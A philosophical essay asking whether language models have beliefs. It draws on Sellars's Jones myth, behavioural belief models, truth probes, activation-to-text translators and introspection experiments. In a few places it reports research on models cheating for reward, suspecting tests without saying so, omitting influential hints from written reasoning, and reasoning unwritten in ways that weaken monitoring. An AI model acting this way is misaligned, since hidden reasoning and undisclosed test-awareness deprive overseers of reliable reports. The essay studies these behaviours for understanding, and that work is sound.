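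The hypothesis was that all sixteen answers about a case depend on one hidden number, *z*. It runs from 0 to 1, and Smolin and Wilder interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. They used most of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on *z*. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

If *z* could be related to the answers in any way, the hypothesis would fit any set of answers. For example, the digits after the decimal point in *z* = 0.1101 could record four yes-or-no answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher *z* always make the relevant action more likely.

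### From a belief to a choice

For questions that set a threshold *τ*, whether directly or through costs or a bet, their formula says roughly that

odds of acting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *τ*)^*β*

The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The slope *β* measures how sharply the model's choices depend on its belief. The full formula also allows for a general bias towards or against acting.

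Suppose that *z* is 0.8 and the threshold is one third. The corresponding odds are 4 and 1/2, and their ratio is 8. With a slope of 2, the odds of acting are 8², or 64 to 1, so the model screens the patient with a probability of about 0.985. With a slope of 0.5, the odds are √8, or about 2.8 to 1, and the probability is 0.74. Two models with the same confidence and the same instructions could therefore differ in how often they screen the patient, one nearly always and the other about three quarters of the time.

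Churchland's hedged law about action doesn't include how often people fail to do what they have reason to do. Here the slope gives the frequency of such failures, and researchers can estimate the slope from one set of cases and check it on another.

### How well the number predicts

*z* predicted the most capable models' answers well. Smolin and Wilder measured this partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model answered them differently. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for these models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. They also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse on both measures.

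Smolin and Wilder then fitted the formula without one of the three ways of setting terms, one of the three subjects, or both. For the most capable models, the formula still accurately predicted what they had left out. Someone who had learned how a model chooses in Werewolf could therefore predict its bets about a kidney patient after seeing a few of its other answers about that patient.

Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. It should have helped if a model had relied on one estimate of the risk when betting and a quite different one when giving medical advice.

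The weaker models show that the hypothesis could have failed. Many of them needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that this might be risk aversion rather than a mistake, but it was largely absent in the strongest models. The two are less clear about whether weak models have beliefs. They first suggest that even these models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities. Later they say that early models may not be worth describing this way. Lewis had similar difficulty saying how closely something must fit the platitudes about belief to count as a belief.

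The results need careful interpretation because every prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning before it answered. A model deciding on a bet may therefore have written that the patient had a 40% chance of disease, and then compared this with the odds. In that case, a visible sentence would explain part of what Jones used hidden thoughts to explain. But it would not explain why the model reached similar estimates each time it was asked about the same patient.

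The other reason is that all sixteen questions came with the same patient profile. A doctor who saw that a patient was old and diabetic could predict higher answers to most of them without supposing that the model believed anything. Cases where the model is wrong would be the most informative. If it greatly overestimated a healthy patient's risk, then screened him and bet that he was ill, its estimate would predict those choices better than the facts about him would.

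### A summary of answers or something behind them

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of variable used to explain behaviour. An intervening variable only summarises what people can observe. For example, a one-in-four chance of winning 20 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars, and saying so makes no claim about the gambler's mind. A hypothetical construct is something assumed to exist, such as the gambler's attraction to the bet. The thoughts Jones posits are hypothetical constructs. Meehl and Sellars were colleagues at the University of Minnesota, where they helped start a centre for the philosophy of science.

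Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to gather evidence for a construct. Suppose that students with high scores on a test sweat more when they hear they have failed an exam. A psychologist can report this without positing anything, but she needs more evidence if she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety. She would expect high scorers to seem tense to their friends and to think less clearly after electric shocks. She would also expect the scores to have little to do with ambition, which might explain the sweating equally well.

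By this standard, *z* has passed a fairly demanding test. It predicted new kinds of decision, and one number did as well as two. Smolin and Wilder could not have predicted the answers to a new kind of question from a bare summary of the answers they had already collected.

But Ryle could have accepted all of this. Solubility also lets us predict what will happen in situations we haven't tried, and he didn't think solubility was a hidden process. Perhaps *z* measures only a tendency to give certain answers about a particular patient.

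The number *z* can't be a thought in Jones's sense. In Jones's theory, a single inner episode causes both the hungry man's remark and his eating. The sixteen answers came from sixteen separate prompts, so no single event inside the model caused them all. It fits better with Sellars's later account of belief as a settled disposition.

The statistical method may itself favour a more realist reading. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that psychologists can't consistently use models with hidden variables unless they take the variables to be real. They also warn that a variable that explains differences between people need not be a cause within each person. Smolin and Wilder largely avoid this problem, because they fitted the formula to each language model separately and compared its answers about different cases. But the first argument concerns only what researchers commit themselves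 to by using such a method. Neither that argument nor a good fit shows that the variables are real.

Smolin and Wilder leave this open. They warn that whatever produces such behaviour in a language model may work quite differently from human belief, a qualification Sellars would have called a commentary. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

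### Is being predictable enough?

Interpretationists would say that this sceptic misunderstands what belief is. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), by which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. On this view, once *z* predicts the system's actions well enough, there is no further question about whether it is a belief.

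Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that on an interpretationist view, very simple creatures might have beliefs and desires, and that having them need not involve consciousness or intelligence. Their paper, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examines whether language models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. One difficulty for that idea is that a model can make up a name for something new, and the name's reference then can't come from an earlier writer. Interpretationists can explain how the name refers by saying that the model intended to refer to the new thing.

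The kidney questions show how little interpretationism might require. Suppose a ten-line program calculates a patient's risk from his age and blood pressure, then compares the result with a threshold the user sets. One number would perfectly predict all its decisions, so the program would pass Smolin and Wilder's test more easily than any language model, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill.

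Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a chess computer. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) looks for a way to allow that language models have beliefs without going that far. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. This is a good reason to treat the two differently. It also means that evidence for belief has to include how widely a system can use its states, so evidence from three subjects is only a start.

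Other philosophers want evidence about what happens inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet important conditions in several theories of representation, including informational and causal ones. Fodor's requirements were stricter, because he thought beliefs involve representations built from parts, as sentences are. Shevlin also mentions a theory that a believer must find contrary evidence unpleasant, which language models probably don't.

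Shevlin suggests that the right requirement for belief depends on what we are trying to explain. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, so a theory of vertebrate vision might require a kind that insects lack, but a theory of animal vision could not. Likewise, a psychologist who studies human belief may require features that someone who studies belief in general would leave out.

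Jones could agree with much of this, but he couldn't be an interpretationist. He treats behaviour only as evidence of thoughts, so a creature might behave just as his theory predicts and have no thoughts. On his view, Smolin and Wilder have made it more reasonable to posit beliefs in language models, but their results could not settle whether the models have beliefs without some evidence about what produces the answers.

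### Attempts to settle the matter quickly

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) respond to critics who think no such evidence is needed because they already know that a language model just predicts the next word. They reply that these critics give no argument for the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A critic could add that word prediction fully explains everything a model does. But if what it does includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that it understands them, and if the critic assumes that it doesn't include this, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

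The critic seems able to avoid that dilemma by describing a model's behaviour neutrally, as producing certain text in reply to other text, and arguing that we can explain all of it without mentioning beliefs. Shevlin's better answer is that we can usually explain the same system at several levels. A complete account of the nerve cells that detect warmth, for example, would not show that nobody ever feels warm.

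Other critics point to silly mistakes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the models to a student who does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But a failure can have other causes. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive words in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

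The explanation meets the standard that Pietroski and Rey set for exceptions to laws. We can check how a model divides words without asking it to count anything, and the way it divides them also explains other trouble it has with spelling. A defender of machine belief who had no such independent explanation for a failure would be making excuses.

Critics also point out that the people who wrote the training text mostly acted in line with their beliefs, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on it gives consistent answers. Grzankowski and colleagues think that arguments from how a model came to behave as it does are a real challenge but don't refute every ascription of mental states. The origin of a skill doesn't tell us what the skill consists in, since even Dick could report his thoughts only because Jones had trained him.

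Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models unless there is a specific reason not to, but that we should be much more cautious about conscious experience. Shevlin similarly distinguishes shallow states, which we ascribe mainly from behaviour, from deep ones, which also depend on how the system works. Nausea is a deep state, so a program that complained of nausea would give us little reason to believe it. Shevlin counts belief as shallow. Fodor would have objected that this assumes his own theory of belief is wrong.

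Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer a more serious argument against ascribing beliefs to models. If a woman says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that only her intention determines which. They argue that a language model can't have the right kind of intention. It works on numbers that stand for chunks of text, and the same sort of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, so it has no information that the numbers stand for words. If it has any beliefs or intentions, the beliefs are about which chunks tend to occur together and the intentions are to predict the next one.

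On this view, *z* predicts only which strings of characters a model will produce. We read "Screen this patient" as advice, but the model hasn't advised anything.

Parts of the argument are weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is at issue. That is true when processing begins, but later stages use the surrounding words to change the encoding, so it differs between a sentence about cricket and one about caves. We also can't simply infer what a system intends from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but Marta isn't trying to have children when she takes the ferry to see her brother.

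Sellars would also have rejected their starting point, since he explained meaning by functional role rather than by speakers' intentions. But his account raises its own difficulty for language models. A model that handles only text can reason with the word "red", but it can't respond to a red berry or pick one. In models that process images and operate software, the word plays more of the role it plays for us, but not all of it.

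### Do the models want anything?

Smolin and Wilder mostly tested beliefs, because they usually told the model what to aim for. Answers to the plain question of whether to screen a patient reveal more about the model's goals. If a model tends to recommend screening once its *z* passes 10%, it is acting as if missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, although nobody told it to weigh the errors that way.

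This inference is only as good as the estimate of *z*. In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.8 and a threshold of one third gave a ratio of 8. A confidence of two thirds and a threshold of one fifth give the same ratio (odds of 2 divided by odds of 1/4), so the formula predicts the same choices. We therefore can't tell from choices of this kind whether the model is surer that the patient is ill, or is less sure but gives more weight to not missing an illness.

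Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by tying *z* to the probability the model states when asked. For the best models, using this one answer achieved over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers. An observer still has to assume that the model states its probabilities candidly, much as Jones relied on his neighbours' candid speech. This assumption matters most when someone suspects a model of deception, because deceiving someone means misleading them about what one believes.

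The goals a model announces may not help predict what it does. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had one of its models run a small shop in its offices, and the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. As Shevlin points out, such a claim is unconnected to anything the system can do. An observer who took the announcement as evidence of an intention would have wrongly expected a delivery. Ascribing to the model the goal of keeping the shop stocked would have been more useful, if its orders to suppliers fitted that goal.

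Cappelen and Dever reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot want anything because it feels neither pleasure nor displeasure. Jones would have no reason to accept it either, since he could model desires on utterances without saying how they feel. A novelist can want to win a prize and feel nothing when she wins it, which counts against the view that wanting something must involve being pleased to get it.

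### What has the belief?

When a person says that it will rain, the belief is clearly theirs, but it is harder to tell what holds the belief when a language model says so. The same trained network takes part in many conversations at once, and it can play a cautious doctor in one and a reckless gambler in another. The belief might belong to the network, to the network in a single conversation, or to the character it is playing.

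Smolin and Wilder investigated the first two possibilities. They asked two models of different ability to reason about how likely something was, without asking them to name a probability, and collected five pieces of reasoning from each model for each of 30 cases in each subject. The model then continued each piece five times, stating a probability each time. Which piece of reasoning an answer continued accounted for about half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case. It should have made no difference if the belief belonged to the network alone.

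In a further test, they predicted a model's answers from other answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions based on the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes much better, but the others usually had some success too. So the network seems to have a general view of the case across conversations, which the reasoning in each conversation modifies. A doctor who thinks about the same patient on two mornings may also reach somewhat different conclusions, but she can remember her earlier conclusion. Shevlin notes that a language model normally loses what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the system has some form of memory.

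The figure of one half describes only the variation among answers about the same case, which might be small. If all the answers about one patient lay between 10% and 12%, it would matter little that half of this variation came from the reasoning.

The experiment didn't test characters, but some philosophers think we should treat everything a model says as role-play and talk about its beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's. Shevlin objects that an actor's performance depends on what the actor really believes and wants. The actor knows the play and means to sound angry. If a language model has no beliefs of its own, it is unclear how it keeps up a character while looking things up, taking in new information and working with other programs. Defenders of the role-play view could answer that training on human text is enough. That answer is fairly convincing when a model claims to have a body, but less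 so when it has to keep track of facts that nobody had written about before the conversation began.

Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to test whether the characters a network plays share its beliefs. They could tell the same network to answer as a cautious doctor and then as a gambler, and infer *z* for each. If only the thresholds changed, it would be natural to say that the two characters shared the network's beliefs but had different goals. If *z* changed too, each character would need beliefs of its own, and the network might have others that neither character expressed.

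## Internal evidence and self-reports in language models

Jones had to judge his neighbours' thoughts from outside. A researcher with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, change any of them, and see what the model writes next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that we should use this access to look for beliefs inside the model. A bet reveals what a person believes because she wants the money, but nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money anyway. This worry now seems less serious, since Smolin and Wilder could predict how capable models would bet for imaginary points. But the behavioural evidence didn't show what produces the models' answers, and internal evidence might help with that.

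### How a probe works

A language model turns each chunk of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. To build a probe, a researcher gives the model many sentences that she has labelled true or false, such as "Penguins can fly." She records the activation at one layer as the model reaches the end of each sentence. Then she trains a small, separate program to recover the labels from the activations. The simplest kind of probe calculates

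score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*

where the *h*s are the numbers in the activation and training sets the *w*s and *b*. A positive score means "true". The probe never sees the sentence, so if it does well on new sentences, the activations must contain something that goes with their truth.

Researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board, then used probes to recover the board position from its activations. A simple probe for black and white squares did badly, but one for "my" and "your" squares did very well. The probe's success therefore depended on the researchers choosing the right concept to look for.

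Detecting whether a model takes a sentence to be true has been harder. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do this, but none of the sentences they used contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France," the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

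Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report their conclusion that models track truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation contains both *t* and *tp*. These are equal in affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those can't separate them, and may simply add them:

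*t* + *tp* = *t*(1 + *p*)

The sum is 2 or −2 for affirmative sentences but 0 for every negated one, so the probe cannot distinguish true negated sentences from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to use *t* alone. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that, in large enough models, truth probes trained on one set of sentences work on another. The failure on negations therefore seems to have been a fault in the early probes rather than a sign that the models had no representation of truth.

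### When is it a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for counting what a probe finds as a belief, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy, which requires that the statements the probe classifies as true mostly be true, at least on questions a well-trained model ought to get right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success.

Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. A researcher can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probe shouldn't classify both answers as true.

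Uniformity requires the same probe to work on different subjects, such as cities, arithmetic and job applicants. A probe would fail this requirement if the direction for truth were reversed for arithmetic.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Jones would care most about this condition because he posited thoughts as causes. A representation can correlate with the output without causing it, just as a shop's electricity meter runs faster when the shop is busy but doesn't bring in customers. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

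Accuracy and coherence aren't enough, because other properties coincide with truth in any set of sentences whose truth we can check. A probe might be tracking whether most Westerners believe a sentence, or whether it is easy to verify online. Accuracy is also an awkward requirement because believers make mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a starting point from which researchers could look for a model's false beliefs. False beliefs would be better evidence, since a model that acts on a falsehood the probe classifies as true can't just be responding to the facts.

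By 2026 there was fairly good evidence for accuracy and uniformity. According to Friedman and Duede, there was still no consensus in May on whether language models have beliefs, and the evidence on use was unclear. In the July version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein also call the data on whether these models have minds inconclusive. Probes can still be useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning credit for a task by cheating. Despite the title, a signal that accompanies cheating need not be knowledge that one is cheating.

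### Start with the role or with behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal states that do what beliefs and desires are supposed to do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers likewise proposes explaining AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. One of his goals is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes.

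Sellars's account of posits supports describing a mental state's role first and then looking for what fills it in the model. Jones left open what thoughts are made of, so finding that out is a separate, later task. A surprise inside the model therefore need not count against the posit. If a model turns out to represent truth along two directions instead of one, that doesn't undermine the posit, just as a chess move sent by telegram can still be castling. But finding a state that fits the description can't show that we described the right role.

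Friedman and Duede press this last point with the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing and accepting. A ferry captain who thinks the fog will probably lift by noon may still plan as though it won't, because a mistake could sink the boat. She accepts that the fog will stay but doesn't believe it. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with her other plans, as a belief would. To tell the two apart, we have to vary her circumstances. New evidence about the weather should change her belief, while a change in the stakes should change only what she accepts. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are far too coarse to distinguish these states in a language model.

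They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Neuroscientists had studied how the fish's brains respond to signals that cover the whole body. Researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

This is a good objection to running probes on lists of unconnected sentences, but researchers can also run a probe while they vary the stakes, for example by telling a model that a mistake would be trivial and then that it would be disastrous. If the decision changed and the probe's reading didn't, the reading would look like a belief. Smolin and Wilder have already found some behavioural evidence of this kind. The number they fitted to models' answers still predicted the models' decisions when they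 changed the stakes.

Friedman and Duede also suggest that scientists could answer many pressing questions by studying what models do, largely setting aside whether they have mental states. This approach is close to the stricter kind of methodological behaviourism. It may be sensible for deciding whether to trust a model with a task, but it would have stopped Jones from asking what was happening while the chess player sat still.

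### Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for something the researcher has chosen in advance. Newer tools are meant to identify what an activation represents without that choice. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in whole sentences.

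The method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

To test whether the descriptions reflect anything the model uses, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations before it wrote the second line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line then ended in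 a way that fitted the edited plan.

The researchers also used the tool to look for cases in which a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Although they could see every number inside the model, they write that they couldn't check these readings directly because its underlying beliefs are "unobservable". They therefore treated the beliefs as posits and checked the readings indirectly. The readings were more common on actual tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

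The descriptions can be badly wrong. Training begins with another model's guesses about what the activations represent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the experimenters asked for false guesses instead. The resulting translator rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, accounting for 68% of the variation against 70%, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Training did remove useless material, since the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed" soon disappeared when the experimenters added it to every guess.

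Sellars's account of meaning can explain this result. The words the two copies exchange get their meaning from how the copies use them, which may differ from how we use them. The copies might be sharing a code that only looks like English. Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 does better, but raters judged plausible only 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

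### Asking the model

Jones trained Dick to report his own thoughts, and several groups have tried something similar with language models. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by asking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, which put it in Tom's position. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

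A model could succeed at this by working out its answer and then describing it, much as Dick could earn applause without introspecting. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked models about their own knowledge of language and found that a model's answers predicted the behaviour of a very similar model as well as they predicted its own.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between flats, loans and other things, using randomly generated weights for each feature. For example, natural light might count for much more than quiet surroundings. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, they gave answers that correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. The researchers then trained them on correct reports about some choices, and the correlation for other choices rose to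 about 0.75. Jones trained Dick in a similar way, but he could never look up the right answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could notice a concept inserted into its activations. To find the pattern for "dust", he recorded the model's activations when he asked it about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an inserted thought in 100 trials without one. Inserting concepts didn't make it more likely to answer "yes"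 to unrelated questions.

In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the inserted concept. He also warns that a model may make up details when it describes how an inserted thought feels.

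Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended partly on those activations, not just on whether the word suited the conversation.

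These experiments still fall short of what Dick learned, because they test whether a model can report a concept such as "bread", while Dick learned to report thoughts that can be true or false, such as "It will rain". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that noticing an inserted concept and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms. In the model Gemma3-27B, some internal features respond to many different disturbances and switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The model can therefore notice a disturbance without identifying the concept that caused it.

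### Are the reports only imitations?

Jones's neighbours had no words for thoughts until he supplied them. Language models never go through this Rylean stage, because they learn from text full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey says this gives them a "playbook" for acting as though they could introspect. A model that reports an inserted thought might only be writing what a character in that situation would say.

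If that were the whole explanation, models should report an inserted thought equally often whether or not anyone had inserted one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares models at different stages of training, and the objection holds for the first stage. When Gemma3-27B had been trained only to predict text, it reported an inserted thought in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one. It could produce such reports, but they didn't depend on what the experimenters had changed inside it.

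The ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart appeared later. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, it emerged when training compared better answers with worse ones. Training an earlier version of OLMo this way raised its rate of correct detections to 14 percentage points above its rate of false alarms. When the same version was trained only to imitate the better answers, its detection rate fell to about 14 points below its false-alarm rate. Imitation alone therefore didn't produce the ability, though the models presumably learned the words they use in their reports by imitation.

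Nobody had designed that training to teach introspection, and it worked with every type of subject matter the researchers tried. They later trained a single fixed adjustment to Gemma's activations to improve its reports, and detection rose by 75 percentage points on concepts they hadn't used in the training. Dick similarly had to go beyond the cases Jones had checked. Training can also suppress reports. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it has inner states may therefore be as uninformative as its claim to have them.

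Language models don't go through a Rylean stage, but neither do actual children. Children hear "think" and "want" from the start, and we don't dismiss their reports as imitation. The lack of this stage therefore isn't enough reason to dismiss a model's reports, which should be judged by whether they depend on the states they describe. It does matter to whether a model could acquire the concept of a thought as Sellars imagined. To test that, someone would have to train a model on text about objects, dispositions and the meanings of words, but never about thoughts, and then teach it Jones's theory.

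### Is written reasoning inner speech?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read it, so it is more like a child's thinking out loud than the inner speech that Jones posited. It also may not show what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in questions and found that, when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The shoppers who didn't mention the position of the stockings may have made a similar mistake. Written reasoning can still affect the answer, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates depended partly on which piece of reasoning it was continuing.

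Text can play the role of a belief even if it isn't an inner state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidates for a language agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in its memory file. Language agents combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. One agent in a simulated town had a written goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Their view is reasonable on a functional account, because the program acts on the sentences in the file. But its designers built it to do so, and they can explain the party by reading the file.

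Models also increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models are learning to think without expressing their thoughts, as the children in Sellars's account do, then explaining model behaviour will increasingly require posits like Jones's. Researchers can, however, test these posits against a model's activations as well as its behaviour.
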